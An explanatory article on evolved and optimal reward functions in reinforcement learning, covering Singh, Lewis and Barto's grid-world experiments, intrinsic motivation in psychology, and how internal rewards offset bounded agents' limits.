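# Evolving reward functions for agents selected by survival

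## Fitness, reward and learned value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent, usually a program or a robot, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The agent's reward function is the rule that turns events into that number, and in most work a person writes it. Mathewson (2024) recounts in *The Reward Problem* that the programmers of a celebrated system for the board game Go chose +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every other moment.

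Animals are born with tastes and aversions shaped by natural selection, because ancestors whose likings led them to learn useful habits left more descendants. Since the early 1990s, researchers have imitated this process in simulation. They create agents with different reward functions, let each agent learn for a lifetime, and keep the reward functions of the agents that ate more, lived longer or reproduced more. The field takes its terms from machine learning, psychology and evolutionary biology, which each use the word "reward" in a slightly different sense.

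### A forager's lifetime

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an agent living in a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps in them divide the grid into four rooms. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners vary from world to world but stay fixed for the agent's whole life of 75,000 time steps. The agent can eat, drink, or step north, south, east or west, though a step sometimes fails. Eating relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking relieves thirst for about ten steps on average, because thirst has a one-in-ten chance of returning on each later step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, so it has to go back and forth between the two corners, although only food counts towards its success.

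The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Here it consists of the agent's two coordinates, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 144 possible states. The agent can choose from six actions in each state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, such as "when thirsty, head for the north-east corner", and learning means changing the policy.

A forager that weighed only its next reward would have no reason to leave the food corner when thirst set in, because the benefit of the trip to the water comes many steps later. Reinforcement-learning agents therefore try to increase the return, the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

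return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward that comes 69 steps later counts for about half as much.

The agent cannot see its future return, so it estimates it with a value function. The forager's value function is a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. Each entry estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best actions the agent knows. With 144 states and six actions, the table has 864 entries, all close to zero at birth. On most steps, the agent takes the action with the highest entry for its current state. With a fixed probability, it acts at random instead, so it can find things it would miss by always following the table.

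After each step an algorithm called Q-learning corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

The bracket on the right is a new estimate of the return, equal to the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

Suppose the forager is at the water, hungry and thirsty, and drinks. The most successful reward function that Singh and colleagues found assigns −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 to being neither, and 1.0 to being thirsty but not hungry, so the reward for this step is −0.05. Suppose also that the old entry for drinking here is 0.20, the best entry in the next state (at the water, hungry, no longer thirsty) is 0.60, and α is 0.1 (all three numbers are invented). The fresh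 estimate is −0.05 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.544, and the new entry is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.544 = 0.2344. The entry rose even though the reward was negative, because drinking led to a state with better prospects.

On the agent's next thirsty visit, the entry for stepping into the water corner rises too, because that step now leads to a state whose best entry is 0.2344. Later, the entry for the step before it also rises. Psychologists called this kind of learned reward secondary long before computers existed. A primary reward is rewarding from the start of life, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding by repeatedly coming before a primary one, as the sight of the water corner does for the forager.

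If the updates are repeated forever, the table converges to the correct values, which give the best policy. Barto, Singh and Lewis note in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that this guarantee strictly requires α to shrink over time, though they keep it small and constant in their own simulations. "Best" here means best for collecting that agent's reward, which may not be best for finding food.

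### One drink, three numbers

In the example, the drink of water contributes zero to fitness and has a reward of −0.05. The value of drinking in that spot has just risen from 0.20 to 0.2344.

Fitness is a measure of an agent's whole life, applied by an observer or by natural selection. In this world it is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, which equals the number of meals. The agent need not be able to sense or calculate its fitness. As Barto and colleagues point out, the discount factor γ is a setting of the agent, and fitness is the total amount eaten whatever the value of γ. A meal at step 74,000 therefore counts as much as a meal at step 40, even though the newborn agent gives the later meal almost no weight.

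Primary reward is the output of the reward function, which stays the same throughout the agent's life and which the agent cannot alter. Learned value changes with every step and differs between agents. Two foragers with identical reward functions will learn quite different value tables if one lives in a world with water in the north-east and the other in a world with water in the south-west. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general rule that selection can build into a reward function only what held true over many generations, such as the fact that thirst prevents eating. The location of water is new in each life, so the agent has to learn it.

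High reward does not guarantee high fitness. Some of the reward functions that Singh and colleagues tried made relief from thirst so attractive that their agents spent far more time free of thirst than the most successful agent did, but ate less. These agents may still have scored very well on their own reward functions. Reward totals therefore can't be used to compare agents with different reward functions, since a function that gave 1 on every step, whatever happened, would always produce the highest total. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the related point that reward allows a fair comparison between agents when it belongs to the environment, but not when it belongs to the agent. A separate fitness function makes a fair comparison possible again.

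### Why reward signals arise inside the animal

Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent, an environment, and an arrow carrying reward from the environment to the agent. Barto, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, says the agent should be read as only the part of an animal that learns from reward. The "environment" then includes the rest of the animal's body and much of its nervous system. The mechanism that issues the reward is therefore inside the animal, although the diagram can seem to show reward arriving from outside it.

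Barto takes from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz a distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that an animal comes back for, and reward signals, which neurons produce. Water is a reward in this sense, while the number −0.05 is a reward signal. (Writers on machine learning mostly call the signal the "reward".) The signal that water produces depends on the drinker's state. An external event such as a word of praise can set off a reward signal, and so can a memory.

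In a 1971 experiment that Barto describes, Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run along an alley to food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that food was now less enjoyable, which shows how directly the internal state affects behavior. The forager with its table of 864 entries could not have done this, because it has to learn the entries for its hungry and sated states separately.

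Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, which is doing something for a specific result such as food or a prize, from intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, as in play or exploration. If every reward signal comes from inside the agent, the source of the reward can't be what distinguishes them. Eating seems extrinsically motivated, but its reward depends on hunger, which is internal. An external object usually arouses curiosity, even though curiosity seems intrinsic.

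### Hull's drive theory and the trouble with curiosity

Another way to draw the line is to call extrinsic rewards primary and intrinsic ones learned. The psychologist Clark Hull in effect took this position in his influential drive theory of motivation, developed in the 1940s and early 1950s. Hull held that bodily deficits give rise to a few primary drives, among them hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Behaviour that reduces a drive is reinforced, so the animal becomes more likely to repeat it. The animal comes to want other things because they have been associated with the reduction of a drive. On this account, an animal comes to enjoy exploring just as the forager comes to like the water corner, because exploring has often led to food.

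Evidence against this accumulated through the 1950s. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a complicated mechanical latch. The monkeys worked at it for hours and learned to open it without error, with no food or water as a reward.

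These results show how strong the urge is, but they are weaker evidence of where it comes from, since a follower of Hull could reply that the monkeys had learned to enjoy handling things long before Harlow studied them. Two other findings bear more directly on the origin. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had almost no opportunity to associate exploring with being fed. And a secondary reward normally loses its power, or extinguishes, unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore goes on motivating animals without any such reinforcement. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity experimentally, concluded that it was less and less plausible to derive exploration from hunger, thirst, pain or the other primary drives.

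Some psychologists tried to save Hull's theory by adding a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to his list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not really drives. They don't come from a bodily deficit, nothing ends them the way a meal ends hunger, and an exploring animal seems to enjoy becoming more curious, whereas Hull's principle implies that it should enjoy becoming less curious. White did not reject drive theory for hunger and thirst, but he thought it was incomplete.

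Everyone in this dispute accepted that exploration is useful, since it helps an animal find food and learn escape routes from predators. They disagreed about whether each animal learns to find exploration rewarding or is born finding it so. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, judge that the weight of evidence favours the inborn view, so they treat intrinsic reward as a kind of primary reward. An animal can then learn to value things that lead to exploration, just as it learns to value things that lead to food. For example, a door that leads to new rooms may become attractive in its own right. Barto allows that some behaviour that looks intrinsically motivated may still rest on learned rewards.

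The remaining distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is one of degree. Eating contributes to reproduction directly and reliably, while play contributes indirectly, through skills the animal may or may not need years later. Barto places the rewards for both on one continuum and reserves "intrinsic" for those furthest removed from reproduction. The forager's reward for quenching its thirst is slightly removed, because water does not itself add to fitness but the forager cannot eat its next meal without it.

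### Meals, lifespan and offspring

So far, "fitness" has meant the number of meals an agent eats. Barto and colleagues use the same measure in a related experiment. They call it a surrogate for reproductive success and say they could just as well have counted acts of procreation. The choice makes little difference for their purpose, which was to show that a good reward function need not copy the fitness function, but it matters a good deal for other purposes.

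Every forager in the grid world lives for exactly 75,000 steps, however hungry or thirsty it gets. They would all be equally fit if fitness were measured by lifespan, even though the number of meals they eat varies enormously. Selection in such a world cannot favour caution about death, because no agent can die early.

Counting offspring can reverse a ranking based on meals or lifespan. In an invented example, forager A takes no risks and puts off breeding. It lives for 1,000 steps, eats 300 meals and leaves one descendant. Forager B breeds whenever it has the reserves, which means it eats less and dies sooner. It lives for 600 steps, eats 200 meals and leaves four descendants. B's line will take over the population even though A eats more and lives longer. Selecting for long life would therefore favor reward functions like A's, while letting the agents breed freely would favor ones like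 B's.

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked in 2006 why people should want anything other than descendants, if evolution selects only for descendants. Barto says their question partly inspired the work on evolved rewards. For simulated agents, the first question is which rewards selection favours when agents must learn the rest for themselves. The second is whether an agent with those rewards values its own survival, or instead values food, water and whatever else happened to accompany survival in the worlds where its ancestors were tested.

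## The optimal reward function and the first searches for it

Researchers needed a way to rank reward functions before they could simulate which ones selection favours. In 2009, Singh and colleagues proposed calling a reward function optimal if an agent that learns from it achieves, on average, at least as much fitness as the same agent would with any other reward function in a given set. In their simulations, a program tested thousands of reward functions, without genes or breeding, and scored each by how many meals the agents that learned from it ate.

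### The definition

A year later, Singh and colleagues wrote the definition as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

r* = argmax over r in R_A of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

E is an environment, such as a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and P gives the probability of each environment. A is the agent, including its senses, its learning algorithm and settings such as its discount factor. A(r) is that agent using the reward function r. The history h records everything the agent observes and does during a lifetime in E. The same agent can have different histories in the same environment because its steps sometimes fail and it sometimes acts at random, so h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩ means that h is sampled from the possible histories.

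The fitness function F turns a history into a single number, such as the number of meals. 𝔼 is the average of that number over two sources of chance, which environment the agent is born into and what happens to it there. R_A is the reward space, the set of reward functions considered for this agent. "Argmax" selects the reward function in that set with the highest average, which is called r*.

In this definition, F can be any function of a whole lifetime, and A can be any agent that uses reward to guide its search for good behaviour. The agent must be able to compute every reward function in the reward space, and the space must contain the fitness-based reward. This reward translates fitness directly into reward, so that the rewards of a lifetime add up to the agent's fitness. If fitness is the number of children, for example, the fitness-based reward can be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other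 times.

The second condition guarantees that r* can never do worse in expected fitness than the fitness-based reward. The fitness-based reward is in R_A, and no reward function in R_A has a higher expected fitness than r*.

The guarantee covers only the average, however. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and three reward functions, with these (invented) numbers of meals per lifetime:

| Reward function | World 1 | World 2 | Average |
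|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 44 | 2 | 23 |
| C | 26 | 24 | 25 |

C is optimal, although B is better in world 1 and the fitness-based reward is better in world 2. If nine agents out of ten were born in world 1, B would be optimal instead, averaging 39.8 meals to C's 25.8. The best reward function therefore depends on how common each world is. It also depends on the agent, since a different learner might eat quite different numbers of meals with the same three reward functions.

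*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) adapts the definition to engineering. A human designer replaces evolution, the designer's goals replace fitness, and the designer can choose the agent's reward function. Sorg also simplified the mathematics by treating the distribution of environments as a single environment in which the locations of things are set at random at the start of the agent's life. The guarantee still holds after these changes, even if the agent discounts later rewards while the designer counts them in full.

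Singh and colleagues ran their experiments to find out whether r* beats the fitness-based reward or only ties with it, and what kinds of events r* rewards. The equation does not determine either.

### One search inside another

Each experiment combines two searches. During its life, an agent searches for good behaviour in its own world by updating its estimates of future reward. Outside the agent's life, a program searches for the reward function that makes this learning most productive of meals. In the first two experiments the program scored each reward function as follows:

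1. Choose a learning rate and an exploration rate (the probability that the agent acts at random).
2. Draw a world at random and put a newborn agent in it, with every entry in its value table close to zero.
3. Let the agent learn for a lifetime and count its meals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in many worlds and take the average.
5. Repeat all of this with other learning and exploration rates, and keep the highest average as the score.

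Because of the last step, each reward function is compared using learning settings that suit it. Otherwise, a good reward function could lose merely because the researchers had chosen an unsuitable learning rate.

The method is slow. Testing each of 3,240 reward functions for a single life of 75,000 steps takes 243 million steps, before any repetition. Singh and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to see what good reward functions look like, and they left faster searches to later work. They did not claim to have found the true r*. They tried only selected values between −1 and 1, and in one experiment they chose those values based on their experience with the environment.

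They expected the search over reward functions to make use of whatever stays the same in every life of an experiment. This includes the agent's learning algorithm and its weaknesses, but not the position of the food and water.

### A reward for water

The forager that has to drink before it can eat lives in what researchers call the Hungry-Thirsty domain. There are twelve ways to place food and water in the four corners. The reward functions in this experiment ignore the agent's location and depend only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so each consists of four numbers. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them and divided them into three classes:

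- Simple fitness-based rewards assign a positive number to being not hungry and zero to everything else.
- Fitness-based rewards assign one number to being not hungry and another number, which can be negative, to everything else.
- Unconstrained rewards can assign a different number to each of the four states.

Many of the unconstrained rewards produced more meals than the best fitness-based one throughout the 75,000 steps. The best simple fitness-based reward did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that agents with simple rewards explored too little. A small negative reward for hunger lowers the value-table entries for actions the agent has tried below their starting level of about zero, so untried actions look better and the agent tries them. If the reward for hunger is zero, the agent has almost nothing to guide its choices until its first meal.

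The winner was the reward function from the earlier example of the forager at the water:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row looks odd because it makes a meal worth more if the agent is thirsty afterwards. This happens after only about one meal in ten, when thirst returns on the same step as the meal. The agent spends most of its life hungry, so Singh and colleagues concentrated on the top row. They define the thirst penalty as the reward for being hungry but not thirsty minus the reward for being hungry and thirsty. Here it is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04.

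They then grouped all the reward functions by thirst penalty and took the best performer in each group. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward had a penalty above zero, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. So the search found a reward for water, although only meals counted towards fitness.

Singh and colleagues also examined what one agent had learned from the best reward function. The agent went back and forth along the corridor between its food and its water, and its choices in the half of the grid it seldom visited were mostly random.

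### When the reward for water is too strong

A rough calculation shows why agents eat less when relief from thirst is too attractive. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give the walk between food and water in the six-by-six grid as 5 steps in the easiest layout and 16 in the hardest. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Suppose the forager walks from the water to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and returns, turning back early if thirst strikes on the way. Under the best reward function, a meal is worth about 0.56 more than a step spent hungry at the water. Ignoring failed steps and discounting, an average trip then works out like this:

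| | 5 steps apart | 16 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst returns | 59% | 19% |
| Meals per trip | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Thirsty steps on the way back | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| Extra reward from meals | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Cost of thirst, penalty 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cost of thirst, penalty 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

With a penalty of 0.04, the trip is worthwhile in both layouts. With a penalty of 0.2, an agent in the hardest layout loses more reward to thirst on the trip than it gains from food. If it learned perfectly from this reward function, it would stand at the water and drink for the rest of its life, with a fitness of zero. In the easiest layout, it would still forage.

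People who write rewards by hand make the same mistake. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a version of this problem. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and chose 1.0 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and −1.0 for both. The best policy under this reward function is to drink forever, because each step at the water earns another positive reward. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners, which is easier, but only 14 did with food and water as far apart as possible. The problem remains a standard test of reward design, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used it in an 11-person study of an aid for choosing reward functions.

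### The same search with other settings

Booth and colleagues also repeated the search, and their results suggest the reward for water is less robust than the 2009 experiment implies. They tested 5,196 reward functions on agents that practised for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each. With the discount factor at 0.99, as in the original, the best reward function was fitness-based, with a thirst penalty of zero. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, whether or not the agent was thirsty.

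Several differences between the two searches might explain this. Booth and colleagues gave their agents 400,000 steps of practice, over five times as many as the original foragers had, and did not tune the learning settings separately for each reward function. They also could not test the winning reward function from 2009, because their permitted values did not include −0.01, although those values did allow a thirst penalty of 0.05.

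They found that the ranking of reward functions changed almost completely when they changed the agent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward function was −1.0 for being hungry, 0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1.0 for being neither. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.04 between the full rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5. This is consistent with the definition, which always refers to a particular agent, but it means that the value of 0.04 for the thirst penalty is not a general fact about thirst.

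The list of candidates matters too. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched the same domain with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs and is not tied to a fixed list of values. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the search found a reward function that produced more meals than the 2009 winner. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly further. The 2009 winner was therefore the best of the 3,240 candidates on its list, but better reward functions existed between the listed values.

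### A reward for opening boxes

The second experiment uses the same six-by-six grid, but with boxes in two of the corners instead of food and water, which gives six possible layouts. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and fully open after that. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat while the box is half-open. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing on each step, and once closed it contains food again. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent sated for one step.

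The reward functions depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes, which gives seven possible combinations. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions under two conditions. In the constant condition, agents live for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, agents live for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. During that first half, an agent can add to its fitness only by learning something useful for the second half. Singh and colleagues meant this as an extreme version of childhood.

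These are the reward functions that did best, with the best fitness-based rewards for comparison:

| State | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
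| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function makes a half-open box more rewarding than any other state in which the agent is hungry. In the constant condition, this reward is positive. In the step condition, it is −0.01, against −0.05 for the other hungry states, so the agent receives no positive reward for the first 10,000 steps but still opens boxes because doing so reduces the penalty. By the time food appears, the agent has already learned where the boxes are and how to reach them, and it eats at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the fitness-based reward start slowly because they still have to learn that opening a box leads to food.

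The best reward function also makes agents run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, whereas agents with the fitness-based reward mostly wait beside one box until it closes. On average, a box takes ten steps to close and the walk between boxes takes fewer, so running is usually more productive. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rate so that it would be. The higher reward for being sated with both boxes open probably encourages the running, since if an agent stays at one box, the other closes.

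Too strong a reward for opening boxes lowers fitness, much as too strong a reward for water does. Some of the 54,000 reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open for more of the time than the winning function did, but those agents did not stop to eat. Eating takes a step, so an agent that skips it reaches the next box sooner. If the reward for opening is large enough relative to the reward for eating, the agent gets more reward by skipping the meal.

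This experiment resembles Harlow's, in which monkeys worked at a latch for hours without food. An agent in the step condition opens empty boxes for half its life, and in the search, agents built this way ended up eating more. The experiment is weaker evidence that selection would produce curiosity unaided, because Singh and colleagues made the state of the boxes one of the few things that a reward function could depend on, in order to allow for play with boxes, and the search then set the numbers. The resulting agents specifically like half-open boxes, a liking that would not help them in a world without boxes.

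### A reward for neglected actions

The third experiment produced the largest effect. The world is a three-by-three grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. The agent is a bird, and a worm lies at the right end of one corridor. The bird can see the worm only from the same square. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

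The bird can't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal, as an ideal bird would. It observes only its position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm on its square, and it plans as if these were all that mattered. It builds a model of the world by counting, instead of correcting a table of action values one entry at a time. If it has taken an action in some state 20 times and reached a particular next state 5 of those times, it estimates the probability of that outcome as 5/20. It assumes that an action it has never tried will change nothing. After every step it updates the model, works out the best plan under it, and follows that plan. It acts at random only when several actions look equally good.

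With the fitness-based reward, the bird has no preferences until it finds its first worm. After that, its model predicts some chance of a worm in the same place. Every fruitless return lowers this estimate, but never to zero, while the estimate is exactly zero for a corridor end where the bird has looked but never found a worm. So the bird keeps returning to the old spot, and it will wait there forever because the new worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the bird eats it.

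Singh and colleagues considered rewards made of two parts:

r = β_F × φ_F + β_c × φ_c

The feature φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The feature φ_c equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten, so it is larger for actions the bird has not taken recently in that state. The weights β_F and β_c set how much each feature counts. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change the bird's plans, so the program had to search only over their ratio and signs.

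| Reward function | Weight for eating | Weight for neglected actions | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

On average over 200 sampled environments, a bird that moved at random ate over fifty times as many worms as one that tried to maximise its meals, and a bird with the best reward function ate almost seven times as many as the random bird. The bird with the best reward function has the same faulty model and still expects worms in places where it has found them before. But each visit to an old spot makes the next visit there less rewarding, so the bird moves on to the corridors it has gone longest without visiting.

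The bird gets very little of its reward from food. Its 409 meals bring in about 60 units of reward over a lifetime, while the reward for neglected actions can add almost 0.989 on each of the 10,000 steps, so eating probably accounts for less than 1% of the total. The small weight for eating is still essential, because without it the bird's only reason to eat a worm it was standing on would be that it had not eaten recently.

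Sorg repeated the comparison over 200,000 steps, twenty times the original lifespan. The fitness-based bird still ate fewer than two worms on average, which shows that it is not merely slow. The bird with the best reward function ate 0.0745 worms per step. Sorg also tested an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked and plans with that information, and it ate 0.1153 worms per step. The evolved reward thus brought a bird without this memory to about 65% of that agent's level, a first hint that such rewards work by making up for an agent's limitations.

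### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward on a continuum

Singh and colleagues take the box and worm experiments as evidence that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only by degree, since the same search produced both kinds. In the constant condition, an agent opens a box one step before eating, so a reward for opening it looks almost as extrinsic as a reward for eating. In the step condition, an agent may open its first box nearly 10,000 steps before there is anything to eat, and the same reward looks more like a taste for play.

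They go further and suggest that, strictly speaking, every primary reward is intrinsic. Sex leads to descendants much more directly than childhood play does, but it is still only a predictor of evolutionary success. Rewards for sex and play would then both be proxies that differ in quality.

The worm experiment also suggests why curiosity seems to come from within. The worms keep moving, but the bird's record of its own recent actions works the same way in every life, so a reward function can rely on it. Singh and colleagues expect evolved rewards often to depend on such internal features, but they do not define intrinsic motivation this way. The reward for opening boxes, for example, depends on objects outside the agent.

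These results are in tension with the well-known advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A reward for opening boxes tells the agent how. Singh and colleagues, who include Barto, still think the advice is sound for people who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without reaching the goal. They found their own best rewards through extensive searches in which thousands of similar candidates did worse.

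### Fitness without death

Like the thirsty forager, the box-openers and the bird cannot die early, and their fitness is the number of meals they eat. The bird that ate one worm lived as long as the bird that ate 409. Singh and colleagues mention that a period of play could include events that risk physical harm, but their boxes contain nothing dangerous.

The rewards for water, half-open boxes and neglected actions are therefore proxies for eating. Whether selection would also produce a reward for staying alive is a separate question, because in a world where agents can die, a careless step can make an agent miss all its later meals.

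## Why a reward other than fitness can produce more fitness

In the worm experiment, the bird rewarded only for eating ate far fewer worms than the one rewarded mostly for neglected actions, even though worms eaten were exactly what the researchers counted. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain such results by the agent's limits. Applied to evolution, their argument has four steps:

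1. An unbounded agent, which has no limits on memory, planning or learning, loses nothing by having fitness as its reward.
2. Real agents are bounded.
3. A different reward can offset a particular limit, and so bring the agent more fitness.
4. Selection therefore favours that reward, if the reward space contains it.

### What an unbounded agent would do

We can describe an agent's behavior as a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations and actions. An unbounded agent with fitness as its reward follows the rule with the highest expected fitness, so no other reward function could lead it to a better rule. Sorg and colleagues conjecture this, while *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists it among the known results.

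An unbounded agent must search for food in the best possible way even when it doesn't know where the food is in its world, so it must start life knowing how common each kind of world is. Outside very small worlds, no program or animal comes close to this. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper that builds on the optimal-reward framework, assumes that all learning agents in practice have limited computing power, data or ways of representing the world.

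### A corridor longer than the plan

An invented example shows how a reward can make up for an agent's limited planning. A corridor has seven cells, with food in cell 7. The agent starts in cell 1 and returns there after each meal. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. The agent knows all this, but it can plan only three steps ahead. It adds up the discounted reward along every three-step path, with a discount factor of 0.99, and takes the first step of the best path. If the two directions tie, it picks one at random.

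The fitness-based reward is 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise. The alternative adds 0.1 each time the agent enters cell 4. The table gives the value of the best path that begins with each step:

| Agent's cell | Fitness-based: left | Fitness-based: right | With 0.1 on cell 4: left | With 0.1 on cell 4: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
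| 4 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.980 |

With the fitness-based reward, the agent wanders at random in the first three cells because every path it can consider has a value of zero. It takes 12 steps on average to reach cell 4, where it can plan far enough ahead to reach the food, and 3 more to eat. With the added reward, it walks straight to the food in 6 steps. An agent that could plan six steps ahead would not need the added reward, since it would already assign a value of 0.95 to the first step to the right.

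The size of the reward matters, as it did for water and boxes. If entering cell 4 gave a reward of 0.6, an agent in cell 5 could get 0.99 by going on to eat, or 1.19 by entering cell 4 twice in three steps, so it would turn back every time and never eat.

### Matching rewards to limits

Sorg and colleagues used a bird in the three-corridor world to test the limit on planning. This time the bird could see the worm from anywhere, and from the worst starting point it had to look eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm. For each planning depth from 0 to 9 steps, they searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for neglected actions, then measured the result over 200,000 steps.

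The best combination helped a great deal between depths 0 and 8. In some cases the bird ate as much as, or more than, a bird with the fitness-based reward that planned two steps further ahead. The combination gave no advantage at depth 0, where the bird does not plan and so no reward can influence it, or at depth 8 and above. A bird that can't see a path to the worm wanders at random if it is rewarded only for eating, but searches the corridors systematically if it is also rewarded for taking neglected actions.

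The same taste had already helped the bird with a poor memory. Two further experiments gave an agent a wrong model of its world. In one, the shortest route to the worm leads through a dark room of two cells that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent concludes that leaving the room sometimes brings it out on the far side, so it keeps entering and leaving on the near side. In the other, a fan on the direct route blows the agent away from the worm, and 95% of its steps there fail. In the agent's model, its movements do not depend on where the worm is, so it keeps trying to push through. Both worlds also have a longer route around the obstacle.

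For these agents, Sorg and colleagues combined a reward for eating with two features of the agent's own learning. One measures how wrong the model's recent predictions have been for a given step. The other is large for actions the agent has seldom tried and shrinks with experience. The search gave prediction errors a strong negative weight, which keeps the agent away from places it cannot model. It gave seldom-tried actions a small positive weight, probably because a newborn agent's model is bad everywhere and a dislike of errors alone could stop it from ever improving. These are the average numbers of worms eaten per step:

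| Reward function | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Fitness-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded compromise | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Ideal agent that takes the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward function also worked well in the world it was not chosen for, and so did a compromise with round weights: 0.25 for eating, −1 for prediction errors and 0.05 for seldom-tried actions. The agent's model was wrong in different ways in the two worlds, but penalizing unpredictable places worked well in both. This makes it more plausible that selection could find such a reward, because the reward would not have to match every detail of the world.

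Sorg and colleagues built all of these worlds to expose a particular limit, and they chose reward features that seemed likely to counter it. The experiments therefore show that helpful rewards exist, but give little evidence of how common they are. They also used a standard test problem they had not designed, Acrobot, in which a program swings a two-part arm by applying force at the middle joint until the tip rises above a line. The usual reward is −1 for every step until the program succeeds. A reward of about −0.1 plus the current height of the tip did better at every resolution of the program's value function except the coarsest, which could not use information about height.

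### Counting the cost of the search

These comparisons ignore the computing time used to find the reward function, which a designer could have used for deeper planning instead. Bratman and colleagues use "weak mitigation" for cases where a better reward exists, and "strong mitigation" for cases where searching for one is a better use of limited computing power than pursuing the original goal directly.

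To test for strong mitigation, they built agents in two parts. One part plans actions to collect reward. The other continually adjusts the reward function during the agent's life and evaluates that function by the designer's original measure. These adjustments take time, so if the time for each decision is fixed, such an agent must plan less deeply than an ordinary one.

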